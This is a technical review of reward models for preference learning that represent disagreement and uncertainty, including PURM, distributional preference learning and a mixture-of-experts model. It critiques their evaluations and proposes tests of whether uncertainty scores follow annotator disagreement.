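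On Chat Hard, PURM's loss was 1.02, which is worse than the 0.69 that a model would get by giving every pair a probability of 0.5. Wide curves would have pulled PURM's predictions towards 0.5 and its loss towards 0.69, so its curves evidently weren't wide enough on these pairs. PURM was almost as overconfident as the Bradley–Terry model. In many of these pairs the worse answer looks appealing, so the high loss reflects a lack of knowledge and is weak evidence about how PURM handles pairs that people disagree on.

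### Reversed labels

To simulate aleatoric uncertainty, Sun and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a fraction of the training pairs, trained PURM on the result and measured its average overlap score on RewardBench. The score rose as the fraction approached one half, then fell as it approached one. A good measure of noise should behave this way, because labels that are all reversed are as consistent as labels that are all correct, and a model trained on them confidently learns the opposite preference. In the later version, the baselines' uncertainty scores showed no such peak near one half.

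However, the peak could appear even if PURM had learned nothing about widths. Suppose labellers were unanimous before the reversal and a plain Bradley–Terry model fits the new labels perfectly. The reward gap for a pair is then the logarithm of the ratio of unreversed to reversed labels. The last column shows the overlap between the two responses' reward distributions at this gap, with every standard deviation fixed at 1.

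| Labels reversed | Bradley–Terry gap | Overlap with a constant width |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 70% | −0.85 | 0.91 |
| 90% | −2.20 | 0.55 |

The overlap peaks at one half even though the widths never change, because conflicting labels bring the two means together. Real labels are noisy before any reversal, which would shrink the gaps but leave the pattern the same. This calculation isn't an experiment, but it shows that the reversal test can't establish whether PURM's learned widths contribute anything.

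The comparison with the baselines was also uneven, because PURM's score depends on both the width of the distributions and the distance between them, while the baselines' scores used only the spread of the rewards. An ensemble's spread has no reason to peak at one half, and for a pair with many labels the error in the estimated gap is smallest there, as the previous section showed. A fairer test would put each ensemble's mean reward and spread into the same overlap formula. The result would probably peak near one half too, because the ensemble's mean gaps shrink in the same way. The entropy of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model's predictions would also peak at one half.

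The reversals affected all pairs at the same rate, as did the label noise that Coste and colleagues added, so the test can't show whether PURM gives a higher score to the pairs that people dispute.

### Unfamiliar domains

To test epistemic uncertainty, Sun and colleagues measured the average overlap score on five datasets from domains they considered unfamiliar to the model. The score was 0.031 on ordinary chat, compared with 0.050 and 0.058 on mathematics, 0.058 on legal questions, 0.046 on Chinese and 0.065 on Japanese. As expected, all five scores were higher than on ordinary chat, by 48% to 110%. Sun and colleagues conclude that PURM can recognise language and tasks beyond its training.

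PURM's likelihood does not require the widths to grow on unfamiliar inputs. Training adjusts the widths only on the training pairs, so on a Japanese legal question the network extrapolates from what it learned elsewhere, and the resulting width could be large or small. An ensemble has several members that might extrapolate differently, but PURM has only one network, so there is no other prediction to compare with its own.

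The scores suggest that the curves are very narrow compared with the differences between rewards. Suppose that all responses have the same σ and that their mean rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation S. The average overlap is then 1/√(1 + S²/(2σ²)), so an average of 0.031 implies that S is about 45 times σ. If S were 4, σ would be about 0.09, and including it would change any preference probability by less than 0.1 percentage points. The model would then be practically equivalent to a Bradley–Terry model.

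This estimate assumes equal widths, and very unequal widths would also reduce the overlap. But it is consistent with training driving the widths towards zero, as the printed code would. The learned widths would settle the matter, but the April 2025 version doesn't report them.

By the same formula, the rise from 0.031 to 0.065 on Japanese means that the ratio of S to σ must have fallen from about 45 to about 22. Either the curves became twice as wide, or the gap between the mean rewards halved. The gap could shrink in any reward model that is worse at telling good answers from bad ones in an unfamiliar domain. That would be a useful warning sign, but an ordinary reward model could provide it just as well.

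A third possible explanation is that the zero point of the rewards varies more between prompts in ordinary chat, which covers many topics, than in a dataset made up only of mathematics problems. Preference labels don't fix this zero point for each prompt, and the printed loss has no centring term. Suppose two prompts each have two responses with mean rewards of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1. The better response to the first prompt has an average overlap of 0.94 with the responses to the second. If the network adds 5 to both rewards for the second prompt, the average falls to 0.09 but no predicted preference changes. Greater variation in the zero points would therefore lower the overlap on chat even if the model were equally certain about both datasets.

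Sun and colleagues also don't report PURM's accuracy on the five unfamiliar datasets in the April version, so a reader can't check whether a higher score meant more mistakes. The model was 96% accurate on RewardBench's Reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code.

Even if both tests worked as intended, they would weaken the claim that PURM captures the noise in preference data, because the same score rises both when labels conflict and when a prompt is unfamiliar. A developer therefore can't tell from a high score whether more labels would help.

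### What Sun and colleagues could reply

A single preference pair can't determine the widths of PURM's reward distributions, but its shared network may be able to learn them by pooling many pairs. PURM had a lower loss than the Bradley–Terry model in all four RewardBench categories, which is consistent with this.

As explained earlier, though, pooling helps only if something stops the network from adjusting the mean gaps instead, and Sun and colleagues don't show that anything in PURM does. The lower loss could also come from adding random noise to the gap during training, which may discourage the model from fitting individual labels too closely, as other forms of random noise do. That benefit would remain even if the final widths were uninformative.

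Sun and colleagues could also say that the overlap score should detect the shrinking gap, since two responses are hard to rank when their means are close. They never claimed that σ alone measures uncertainty. In the later version, they compared the overlap score with the raw standard deviation, and the overlap score did better.

This is a good defence of the overlap score, but it weakens the case against earlier methods. The overlap score combines the widths with the distances between mean rewards, so if it beats the widths alone, much of the useful information comes from the distances, which a Bradley–Terry model also provides. To show that PURM has learned something about disagreement that an ordinary model can't represent, Sun and colleagues would need to compare it with a Bradley–Terry model that uses the same overlap formula and one constant width for every response.

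## Other reward models that represent disagreement

PURM learns the width of each reward distribution from ordinary preference pairs, which leave most of the widths undetermined. Other models build in an explicit explanation of why labels conflict, or train on labels that record more than which response won. What a model can learn about disagreement depends on which of these approaches it uses.

### Why Bradley–Terry models rank by average win rate

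*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses what an ordinary reward model learns when hidden context affects the labels. The utility u(a, z) measures how good response a is in context z, which might be the labeller's identity, instructions or mood. Given z, the labeller always picks the response with the higher utility, so all the variation in the labels comes from z. The preference probability p(a, b) is the share of contexts in which a is preferred to b.

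They prove that a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average win rate mentioned earlier. The proof assumes unlimited labels spread evenly over all pairs. At the lowest possible loss, a tiny change to any one reward makes no difference to the loss. Without a penalty on large rewards, this requires, for every response a,

Σ_b σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ_b p(a, b),

where σ is the logistic function and the sums run over the other responses. The right-hand side adds up the response's actual win rates. The left-hand side adds up the win rates that the model predicts, which rise with r_a. A response with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher reward. The result also holds with the usual penalty.

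Average win rate and average utility can give different rankings. The utilities below come from a case that Siththaranjan and colleagues construct, with ten people in place of the contexts. The last column gives the Bradley–Terry rewards that best fit these people's choices, with C's reward set to zero.

| Answer | Utility | Average utility | Average win rate | Bradley–Terry reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
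| A | 10 to six people, 0 to four | 6.0 | 60% | 1.03 |
| B | 3 to nine people, 1 to one | 2.8 | 65% | 1.17 |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 25% | 0 |

Answer A has by far the highest average utility, and it beats each of the others by six votes to four. The reward model still ranks B first, because B beats C nine to one, and it predicts that A beats B only 46% of the time. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often and the KL penalty has β = 0.1, the best policy gives B about four times as often as A.

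The ranking also depends on which responses are in the dataset. Without C, the model would learn a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of A. Annotators can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the six people who like A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 35% and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a known weakness of the Borda count in elections.

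This rule gives little weight to how strongly people feel. They show that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile across people, where the percentile is the share of other responses it beats in a person's own ranking. In their main example, most users of a college-advice chatbot come from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which greatly harms the few who need them. They add that ignoring strong feelings can also be a safeguard, since a small group with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

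If hidden context adds the same kind of independent variation to every response, ranking responses by win rate gives the same order as ranking them by average utility. In general, though, no method can recover average utility from comparisons. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, response B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, an average of 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B, so even unlimited comparisons can't show which response is better on average.

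### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a distribution of utilities for each response. One version predicts the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution and uses Thurstone's formula for the preference probability. A categorical version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced utilities between 0 and 1. Its preference probability is the chance that a draw from one response's distribution exceeds a draw from the other's, with ties counting as half. Both versions model only aleatoric uncertainty. The researchers state that the method does not model uncertainty from limited data, and that its distributions need not narrow even with infinite data.

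In a synthetic test, the responses were numbers between 0 and 1. A number below 0.8 had a utility equal to its value, and a higher number had a utility of either twice its value or zero, with equal probability. The average utility of 0.9 is therefore higher than that of 0.79, but its win rate is only about 50%, compared with 89% for 0.79. An ordinary reward model followed the win rates. The distributional models correctly gave wide distributions to the numbers above 0.8. The test is a favourable case because every response can be compared with every other.

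The formulas also draw the two utilities in a comparison independently, although one person judges both responses. This test doesn't expose that weakness. Suppose half of users like religious replies and half dislike them, but everyone agrees that one devout reply is better written than another. The better reply is worth 4 to the first group and −2 to the second, and the worse one is worth 3 and −3. Everyone prefers the better reply, but independent draws from these distributions would favour it only 75% of the time. Training on such a pair pushes the model to narrow both distributions, although people disagree strongly about each reply.

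Siththaranjan and colleagues tested language models on HH, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Most harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so in the original data the models could tell from the prompt which criterion applied. To prevent this, the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original raters 63% of the time when it used the same criterion. The team then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open language model, on each type of label and on both together.

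To measure hidden context across a dataset, they calculated

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance of the distributions).

A lower value means that hidden context accounts for more of the variation in utility.

| Training labels | Mean–variance model | Categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

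The measure was lowest for the mixed labels in both models, so it detected the conflict. But its values have no absolute meaning, since 0.53 came from conflicting labels in one model and from a single criterion in the other. The measure also rises if a model's arbitrary zero points vary more between prompts.

The team then collected 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into answering a harmful request. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer, and the team counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how often each model scored the more helpful answer higher on ordinary prompts. The "cautious" rows show the results when answers are ranked by the 1st percentile of their score distributions, which is μ − 2.33σ for a bell curve.

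| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers harmful answer | Picks more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean–variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean–variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

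Both models did worse than the ordinary one when they ranked answers by their means, so predicting a distribution did not help by itself. The cautious categorical model preferred the harmful answer in about 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the ordinary model. The cautious mean–variance model preferred it in 38, a smaller improvement that could partly be luck.

This experiment is better evidence for learned widths than the tests of PURM's overlap score. If every bell curve had the same width, subtracting 2.33σ would not change the ranking of the answers, so the fall from 30.5% to 20.3% must come from differences in width. The widths may differ because of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, as Siththaranjan and colleagues argue, or because harmful answers are unlike most of the training data. The experiment measured the reward models' preferences and did not involve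 training a policy.

### Training on scores

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on annotators' scores for attributes such as helpfulness and correctness, which contain information that a choice between two answers lacks. The model predicts a normal distribution of scores to represent aleatoric uncertainty, and an ensemble of such models represents epistemic uncertainty.

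The standard loss for fitting a bell curve to a score s is

log σ + (s − μ)²/(2σ²).

The average loss over many scores is lowest when μ is their mean and σ² is their average squared distance from it. If half the annotators give a response 5 and half give it 1, the best fit has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. If everyone gives it 3, the mean is the same but the standard deviation shrinks towards zero. The scores determine both the mean and the standard deviation, so a change in the mean can't compensate for a wrong standard deviation, as it can with pairwise data.

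An ensemble of such models then divides the variance in two, in the same way as the formula for predicted preferences:

total variance = average of σ_k² + variance of μ_k.

Suppose five ensemble members predict means of 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, each with a standard deviation of 2. The aleatoric part is 4 and the epistemic part is 0.02, so people disagree about the response and more data of the same kind would change little. If the means are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and each standard deviation is 0.5, the aleatoric part is 0.25 and the epistemic part is 2. The epistemic part still does not include errors that all the members share.

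The aleatoric estimate depends on the quality of the scores. With one score per response, the model can't distinguish disagreement about a response from differences in quality that it fails to detect. If a dataset keeps only the average of several annotators' scores, the predicted spread will be too small. For example, the average of four independent scores, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of only 0.5. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators use scales differently and inconsistently, and the model also treats this as disagreement.

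A bell curve also fits polarised scores badly. For the response that half the annotators score 5 and half score 1, it peaks at 3, which nobody chose. Nicolai Dorka's *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) avoids this by predicting several quantiles of the reward. The τ-quantile is the value that a share τ of the scores fall below. Quantile regression estimates it by finding the q that minimises a loss, which is τ(s − q) for each score s above q and (1 − τ)(q − s) for each score below. Raising q slightly lowers the loss in proportion to τ for each score above q and raises it in proportion to 1 − τ for each score below, so these effects balance when a share τ of the scores lie below q. For the polarised response, the 10% and 30% quantiles would both be 1 and the 70% and 90% quantiles would both be 5, so the quantiles would show both groups of scores.

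*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward model with several output heads. According to Sun and colleagues, training begins with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, then uses a squared-error loss to train the heads, whose variances indicate their confidence. During policy training, the method balances the usual reward against the lowest reward from any head.

Squared error needs a numerical target, which preference pairs don't provide. If the targets are scores from the first phase, each response has one fixed target, so the variance shows how hard that score is to predict from the text and contains no direct information about whether people disagree. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, the multi-head model was right on 81.4% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 82.9% for the ordinary model, although the multi-head model had the highest accuracy on Chat Hard (52.7%).

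### Ordinal ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* returns to pairwise data but has the model predict the probability of each rating on a fixed scale. The language model's existing output layer supplies these probabilities, so the method needs no new one. The preference probability is

P(A preferred to B) = Σ_s p_A(s) · P(rating of B is below s).

The paper derives this formula from a continuous version in which each response has a distribution of quality and the higher draw wins. With Gumbel distributions of equal spread, this version becomes the Bradley–Terry model, as mentioned earlier. To see why, let A's quality have a Gumbel distribution centred on r_A, so that the probability of a draw below s is exp(−e^(r_A − s)), and likewise for B. The probability that A's draw is higher is

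∫ e^(r_A − s) exp(−e^(r_A − s)) exp(−e^(r_B − s)) ds.

Substituting t = e^(−s) turns this into the integral of e^(r_A) exp(−t(e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))) over all positive t, which equals e^(r_A)/(e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)), the Bradley–Terry formula. (The match is exact only if quality has no upper or lower limit, whereas the paper confines it to a fixed range.)

The formula for ratings closely resembles the categorical version of distributional preference learning, except that it counts a tie as a win for neither response, which affects the widths of the predicted distributions. If the model puts all the probability for both responses on the same rating, each has a zero chance of winning, and the loss is infinite whichever one the labeller chose. If labellers split 50–50 between responses A and B, spreading both distributions evenly over ten ratings gives each response a 45% chance of winning and an average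 loss of 0.80. Putting half of A's probability on the top rating and half on the bottom, with B's in the middle, gives the lowest possible loss, 0.69.

Evenly split pairs therefore push at least one distribution to widen, and PURM and distributional preference learning lack this signal. But two answers that nobody can tell apart produce the same signal, so a wide distribution doesn't show that people hold opposing views. The distributions can also have several peaks, which the paper argues lets them capture disagreement among annotators, but single choices don't determine whether those peaks exist.

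The method can also combine ordinary preference pairs with labels that mark a response as good, normal or bad. Training then concentrates each labeled response's probability in the matching part of the scale. These labels fix the level of the ratings, much like the thresholds that Fang and colleagues proposed, but one label per response contains no information about disagreement.

The main results measure accuracy, which doesn't show whether the widths follow disagreement. A 32-billion-parameter version built on Qwen2.5, an open language model, averaged 74.2% over four benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o and 68.6% for a Bradley–Terry model with 27 billion parameters. The comparison is uneven because the base models differ, and the Bradley–Terry model was better on two of the four benchmarks, by 4.4 and 0.6 percentage points. Adding the quality labels changed the overall averages by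 between −0.3 and +0.7 points.

### A mixture of experts

The PRISM reward model of Zhou and colleagues represents opposing tastes with several bell curves per response. They train small output heads, called experts, on top of a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters. The main version has eight experts, each of which predicts the mean and standard deviation of one curve. Zhou and colleagues interpret differences between the experts' means as differences in taste.

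In the first stage of training, each expert k computes its own preference probability with PURM's likelihood. Instead of sampling, it uses an approximation by the physicist David MacKay:

P_k ≈ σ(gap in means / √(1 + (π/8) × sum of variances)).

Training maximises the average of these probabilities over the experts. A label therefore counts nine times as much in training an expert that gives it a probability of 0.9 as in training one that gives it 0.1, so the experts specialise. Wide distributions also weaken the training signal to an expert's mean, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a safeguard against learning from ambiguous labels.

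The second stage freezes the experts and trains a router, which reads the prompt and any recorded context, such as the criterion for judging, and gives each expert a weight. The context is important because, without it, two opposed experts and two undecided ones can predict single labels equally well. When the data records which criterion applied, the opposed experts predict the labels better.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model on RPR, a synthetic dataset in which each pair has two criteria that lead to opposite preferences. Some experts' rankings were strongly negatively correlated, so the model had separated the conflicting criteria. Its average accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 65.9% for a Bradley–Terry model that didn't receive the context and 82.2% for MiCRo, an earlier mixture model that did. On HelpSteer2, the model scored 79.1%, Bradley–Terry 76.3% and MiCRo 78.3%. Most of the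 gain over the Bradley–Terry model on RPR therefore seems to come from the context and the multiple experts, which MiCRo also had, and little from the learned widths.

The two stages also use different formulas to predict preferences. In the second, the router combines every expert's score distribution for one response with every expert's distribution for the other, and the response with the higher drawn score always wins. In the first, the drawn scores only set the Bradley–Terry probability of winning. Suppose an expert gives two responses means of 1 and 0 and the smallest allowed standard deviation, 0.3. It predicts a 72% chance that the first response is preferred in the first stage and 99% in the second, although the standard deviations were learned under the first formula.

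Combining different experts' views has the same problem as independent draws. If one expert represents each group of users in the example of the two devout replies, with equal weights and standard deviations of 0.3, each expert predicts that the better reply is preferred 99% of the time. The combined prediction is only 75%, because it also compares the hostile group's score for the better reply with the friendly group's score for the worse one. Zhou and colleagues include these combinations because several criteria may apply to a prompt at once, and because the combinations give the router a smoother training signal.

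It is unclear what the widths measure. Zhou and colleagues say the widths measure epistemic uncertainty, which they define as low-conviction judgements caused by ambiguity or a lack of expertise. An earlier version of their abstract called it "Cognitive Uncertainty". When annotators lack conviction, their labels vary however many a developer collects, so most of this uncertainty is aleatoric under the coin definition. However, Zhou and colleagues tested the widths on unfamiliar data, and found that the average variance was 25% higher on RewardBench than on HelpSteer2, which the model had trained on. They did not check whether the widths are larger for pairs that annotators disagree on.

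### Did the earlier models lack foundations?

Distributional preference learning predates PURM by more than a year, learns a distribution for each response from ordinary preference pairs, and was built to represent variation in the labels. The April 2025 version of PURM doesn't cite it. MacKay's approximation shows how similar the two likelihoods are, because it turns PURM's preference probability into

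Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² + 8/π)).

This is the mean–variance model's formula with a constant of about 2.55 added to the variance. The claim that existing methods missed the uncertainty in preference data is therefore not true of all earlier work.

Of the models that Sun and colleagues do cite, their criticism fits the multi-head model best, because nothing about how people label determines how to weigh the usual reward against the lowest one. It doesn't fit the Uncertainty-aware Reward Model well. Sun and colleagues object that earlier methods need additional data, but this model uses the additional scores to determine the widths of its distributions. Fitting a distribution to scores and quantile regression are both standard statistical methods.

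The theorems in *Distributional Preference Learning* describe what ordinary reward models learn and prove that comparisons can't always reveal average utility, but none of them shows that the predicted distributions match the real ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave the question of when the distributions would match to future work, and the derivation of PURM's loss doesn't answer it either.

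## Testing whether an uncertainty score follows the noise

Only measurements on a trained model can show what an uncertainty score responds to, because a derivation shows only what it should respond to. A tester can compare the score with repeated human labels, deliberately reverse some training labels, enlarge the training set, or try unfamiliar prompts. Each test needs controls because it can give a good result for the wrong reason.

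### Four kinds of pair

People may agree or disagree about a pair, and the training data may or may not contain many pairs like it. The table shows what an ideal model would output in each case, assuming the common kinds of pairs have plenty of training labels. A variance head is the part of a reward model that predicts the width of a response's reward distribution.

| Pair | Ensemble spread of the reward gap | Reward gap | Variance head |
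|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, agreed: a correct recipe and a garbled one | Low | Large | Narrow |
| Familiar, disputed: a long and a short answer about which necklace to give | Low | Near zero | Wide |
| Unfamiliar, agreed: two answers on Japanese contract law, where 98 lawyers in 100 prefer the same one | High | Unreliable | Narrow |
| Unfamiliar, disputed: two contract clauses that split lawyers evenly | High | Unreliable | Wide |

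The ensemble spread should change only with how familiar the model is with the material, and the width only with how much people disagree. A gap near zero on a legal pair could mean that lawyers disagree or that the model has learned no contract law. Real variance heads don't fully behave as the last column describes, because ordinary preference pairs barely determine the widths and training doesn't adjust them on unfamiliar text.

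A test set has to vary disagreement and unfamiliarity separately. If the disputed pairs are also the unfamiliar ones, the spread and the width should both rise, and the tester can't tell which kind of uncertainty each one measures. Comparing the recipes with the necklace answers isolates the effect of disagreement, and comparing the recipes with the agreed legal pair isolates the effect of unfamiliarity.

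### Test 1: repeated labels

The test uses pairs that several people labelled, with all of those labels kept out of training. A rank correlation shows whether the uncertainty score rises with the label variance, p(1 − p). Alternatively, the AUROC shows how well the score separates disputed pairs from the rest. An aleatoric score should do well. An epistemic score should show little relation to the variance once the model has plenty of data.

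The control is the size of the reward gap between the two responses in an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. A variance head adds information only if it identifies disputed pairs whose reward gap is not small.

With few labels per pair, every method looks worse than it is. Suppose half the pairs split people 50–50, the other half split them 95–5, and a pair counts as disputed if four labellers don't all agree. One in eight of the 50–50 pairs will look unanimous, and about 19% of the 95–5 pairs will look disputed. Even a score that separated the two groups perfectly would reach an AUROC of only about 0.85.

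*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* points out that squared error is also biased when it is measured against the observed vote share instead of the true one. With n labels per pair, it is too high by p(1 − p)/n on average, where p is the true share. A perfect model would therefore have an average squared error of 0.0625 on pairs with four labels and a true share of one half, and zero on pairs where all annotators would agree. The tester can correct for this by subtracting the average of s(1 − s)/(n − 1) from the mean squared error, where s is the observed share.

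Predicted disagreement can also correlate well with human disagreement while being far too high or too low overall. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) therefore recommends two measures, the correlation between predicted and human variance and the distance between the predicted and human label distributions. Suppose the true preference probabilities for three pairs are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and a model predicts 0.90, 0.93 and 0.97. It ranks the pairs correctly by disagreement but greatly understates how much people disagree on each. A model that predicts 0.7 for all three is closer on average but doesn't show which pairs people disagree on more.

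In rating data, the average rating also limits how much raters can disagree. On a scale from 0 to 4, a response with an average of 2 can have a variance of up to 4, while one with an average of 3.8 can't exceed 0.76. A model that only recognised mediocre answers would therefore find many of the disputed ones. The tester should compare responses with similar average ratings and plot the predicted widths against the predicted means. When Fang and colleagues trained a bell-curve model on HelpSteer2, its predicted widths and means were strongly correlated, and the threshold labels they propose weakened that correlation.

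### Published results against human labels

Few researchers have tested reward models this way. In the most detailed test, by Zhang and colleagues, distributional models detected disputed pairs somewhat better than chance, and single-score models did slightly worse than chance. Larger single-score models did no better. On MultiPref, one with 27 billion parameters scored 0.49 and one with 70 billion scored 0.40. The larger model's reward gap was therefore bigger on the disputed pair in about 60% of comparisons, whereas a useful signal would usually be smaller on the disputed pair.

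Wang, He and colleagues (2026) report the newest test in *Diffusion Reward Models*. Their model generates a reward by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, guided by a frozen language model's representation of the prompt and response. Each run gives a different reward, so repeated runs sample a reward distribution that can have several peaks. They trained the model on 569,000 examples with scores for up to 19 attributes.

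They compared its samples with the individual ratings in HelpSteer2. The table gives three distances between the predicted and human distributions, where lower is better. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability would have to move along the rating scale to turn one distribution into the other. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) and L1 distances compare the probabilities of each rating without accounting for how far apart the ratings are.

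| Prediction | Helpfulness: Wasserstein, JS, L1 | Correctness: Wasserstein, JS, L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 0.804, 0.215, 0.907 | 0.846, 0.251, 1.006 |
| The dataset's overall distribution, for every response | 1.030, 0.231, 1.012 | 1.019, 0.224, 0.994 |
| A single score for each response | 1.032, 0.254, 1.407 | 0.995, 0.415, 1.386 |

The diffusion model was closest on all three measures for helpfulness. For correctness, giving every response the same overall distribution did slightly better on two of the three. None of the baselines predicts a separate distribution for each response, so a bell-curve model trained on the same scores would have been a stronger baseline. Even a perfect model wouldn't reach a distance of zero, because each response has only a handful of ratings.

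Wang and colleagues also counted how often the model's samples fell into separate regions of the scale. They did so for 38% of responses whose helpfulness ratings were within one point of each other, 56% of those whose ratings were at least two points apart, and 63% of those with both low and high ratings. As a yes-or-no detector of ratings at least two points apart, this separation has an AUROC of about 0.59. The bell-curve model of Zhang and colleagues had a similar AUROC of 0.58 on HelpSteer2, but that test used pairs of responses instead of single responses.

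*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* instead trains an ensemble of reward models and aims to match the share of models that prefer a response to the share of annotators who prefer it. Training adds one model at a time, fits it to the remaining error and adjusts the members' weights. The ensembles matched annotators' vote shares better than the best possible single reward function. That baseline is weak because it uses only the function's ranking, which amounts to predicting unanimity on every pair. On a 60–40 pair, its prediction is off by at least 0.4, while a Bradley–Terry model can predict 0.6.

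Work outside reward modelling gives no reason to expect ordinary confidence measures to follow annotator disagreement. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) compared 11 indicators across 29 models and found that the models' signs of difficulty behaved clearly differently from annotator disagreement.

### Test 2: reversed labels

The tester trains several copies of the reward model, each with a different share of the training labels reversed, and computes every copy's uncertainty score on the same unaltered test pairs. An aleatoric score should rise as the reversed share increases from zero to one half. An epistemic score may also rise when labels are scarce, but that rise should shrink as the dataset grows.

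Conflicting labels also close the reward gap, so the tester needs to compute the score twice, once with the learned widths and once with the same width for every response. Only the difference between the two curves is evidence about the widths. PURM's reversal experiment lacked this control.

To check whether a score finds the contested pairs, the tester can reverse half the labels on one recognisable group, such as cooking prompts, and none on another, such as coding prompts. A score that follows the noise should then be higher on new cooking prompts than on new coding prompts. The constant-width control applies here too, because the gaps will also be smaller on cooking prompts.

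The score has less room to rise when the labels are already noisy. If everyone agrees, reversing a quarter of the labels raises the variance from 0 to 0.19. If people already split 80–20, it rises only from 0.16 to 0.23. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), shuffling labels raised the aleatoric estimate less on brain-signal data than on images, because the estimate was already high. The estimates also differed much more between Bayesian methods than between the two image datasets, so a result for one method is weak evidence about another.

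Studies also define noise rates differently. *Not Just How Much, But Where* replaces image labels at random. Doing this to 50% of preference labels would reverse only 25% of all labels, because half the replacements would match the original label.

### Test 3: more data

The tester trains the model on larger and larger samples from the same source. The simplest case is a single pair of responses, each preferred by half of the people.

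| Labels on the pair | Standard error of the preference probability | Standard error of the reward gap | Variance of the next label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 160 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

An epistemic score should halve each time the number of labels quadruples, while an aleatoric score should settle at a fixed value. For a neural network trained on many different pairs, the halving is only a rough guide. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) found this general pattern in image models, where epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew and aleatoric uncertainty stayed about the same.

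A score that never changes would look aleatoric in this test, so the test is useful only alongside repeated labels. The test can also mislead if the loss keeps pushing the widths towards zero, as the loss in PURM's printed code would. A larger dataset then brings more training steps and therefore narrower widths, which would look like epistemic uncertainty. The tester can reduce this problem by stopping each training run when its loss on held-out pairs stops improving.

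A good aleatoric estimate may also fall as training data grows. Suppose people split evenly on half the pairs and all prefer the first response in the rest. A model with little data might not distinguish the two groups, and would then predict a 0.75 probability that the first response is preferred in every pair, which implies a variance of 0.19. With more data it could separate the groups, and the average variance would fall to its true value of 0.125. The difference came from the model's inability to separate the clear pairs from the divided ones.

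Since ensemble members can share a mistake, the tester should check that their error on held-out pairs falls along with their spread.

### Test 4: unfamiliar prompts

One test compares an uncertainty score on familiar pairs with its score on pairs from a domain that the preference data doesn't cover. An epistemic score should be higher on the unfamiliar pairs, while an aleatoric score should match how much people disagree in the new domain, which may be more or less than in the old one.

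In the 2017 image study, epistemic uncertainty rose on data far from the training set, but aleatoric uncertainty didn't. However, *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2022) found that aleatoric estimates were unreliable on unfamiliar inputs and that learning one kind of uncertainty affected the other. Ensembles separated the two best overall, while one Bayesian method estimated no epistemic uncertainty.

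A language model's pretraining data may include a lot of text from a domain that is missing from the preference data, such as Japanese law. The tester should therefore measure accuracy in the new domain. If accuracy holds up, a higher uncertainty score is a false alarm. If accuracy falls and the reward gaps shrink with it, any score that depends on the gap will rise even if the widths do not change.

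Shifts in the rewards' arbitrary zero points can look like a change in uncertainty, so the tester should measure an ensemble's spread on the difference in reward between two responses. Repeated labels on a small set of pairs can be used to estimate how much people disagree in the new domain. With two independent labels on each of 200 pairs, the estimated disagreement rate has a standard error of at most about 3.5 percentage points.

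### What one label per pair can check

Datasets with one label per pair can still show whether a model's probabilities are right on average. A model is calibrated if, among the pairs where it predicts 0.8, labellers choose the first response 80% of the time. To measure this, testers sort the predictions into bins and compute the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_m/n) × |observed share in bin m − average prediction in bin m|,

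where n_m of the n pairs fall in bin m. Suppose a model predicts 0.8 on 1,000 pairs and 0.6 on another 1,000, and labellers choose the first response 700 times in the first group and 600 times in the second. The ECE is 0.05.

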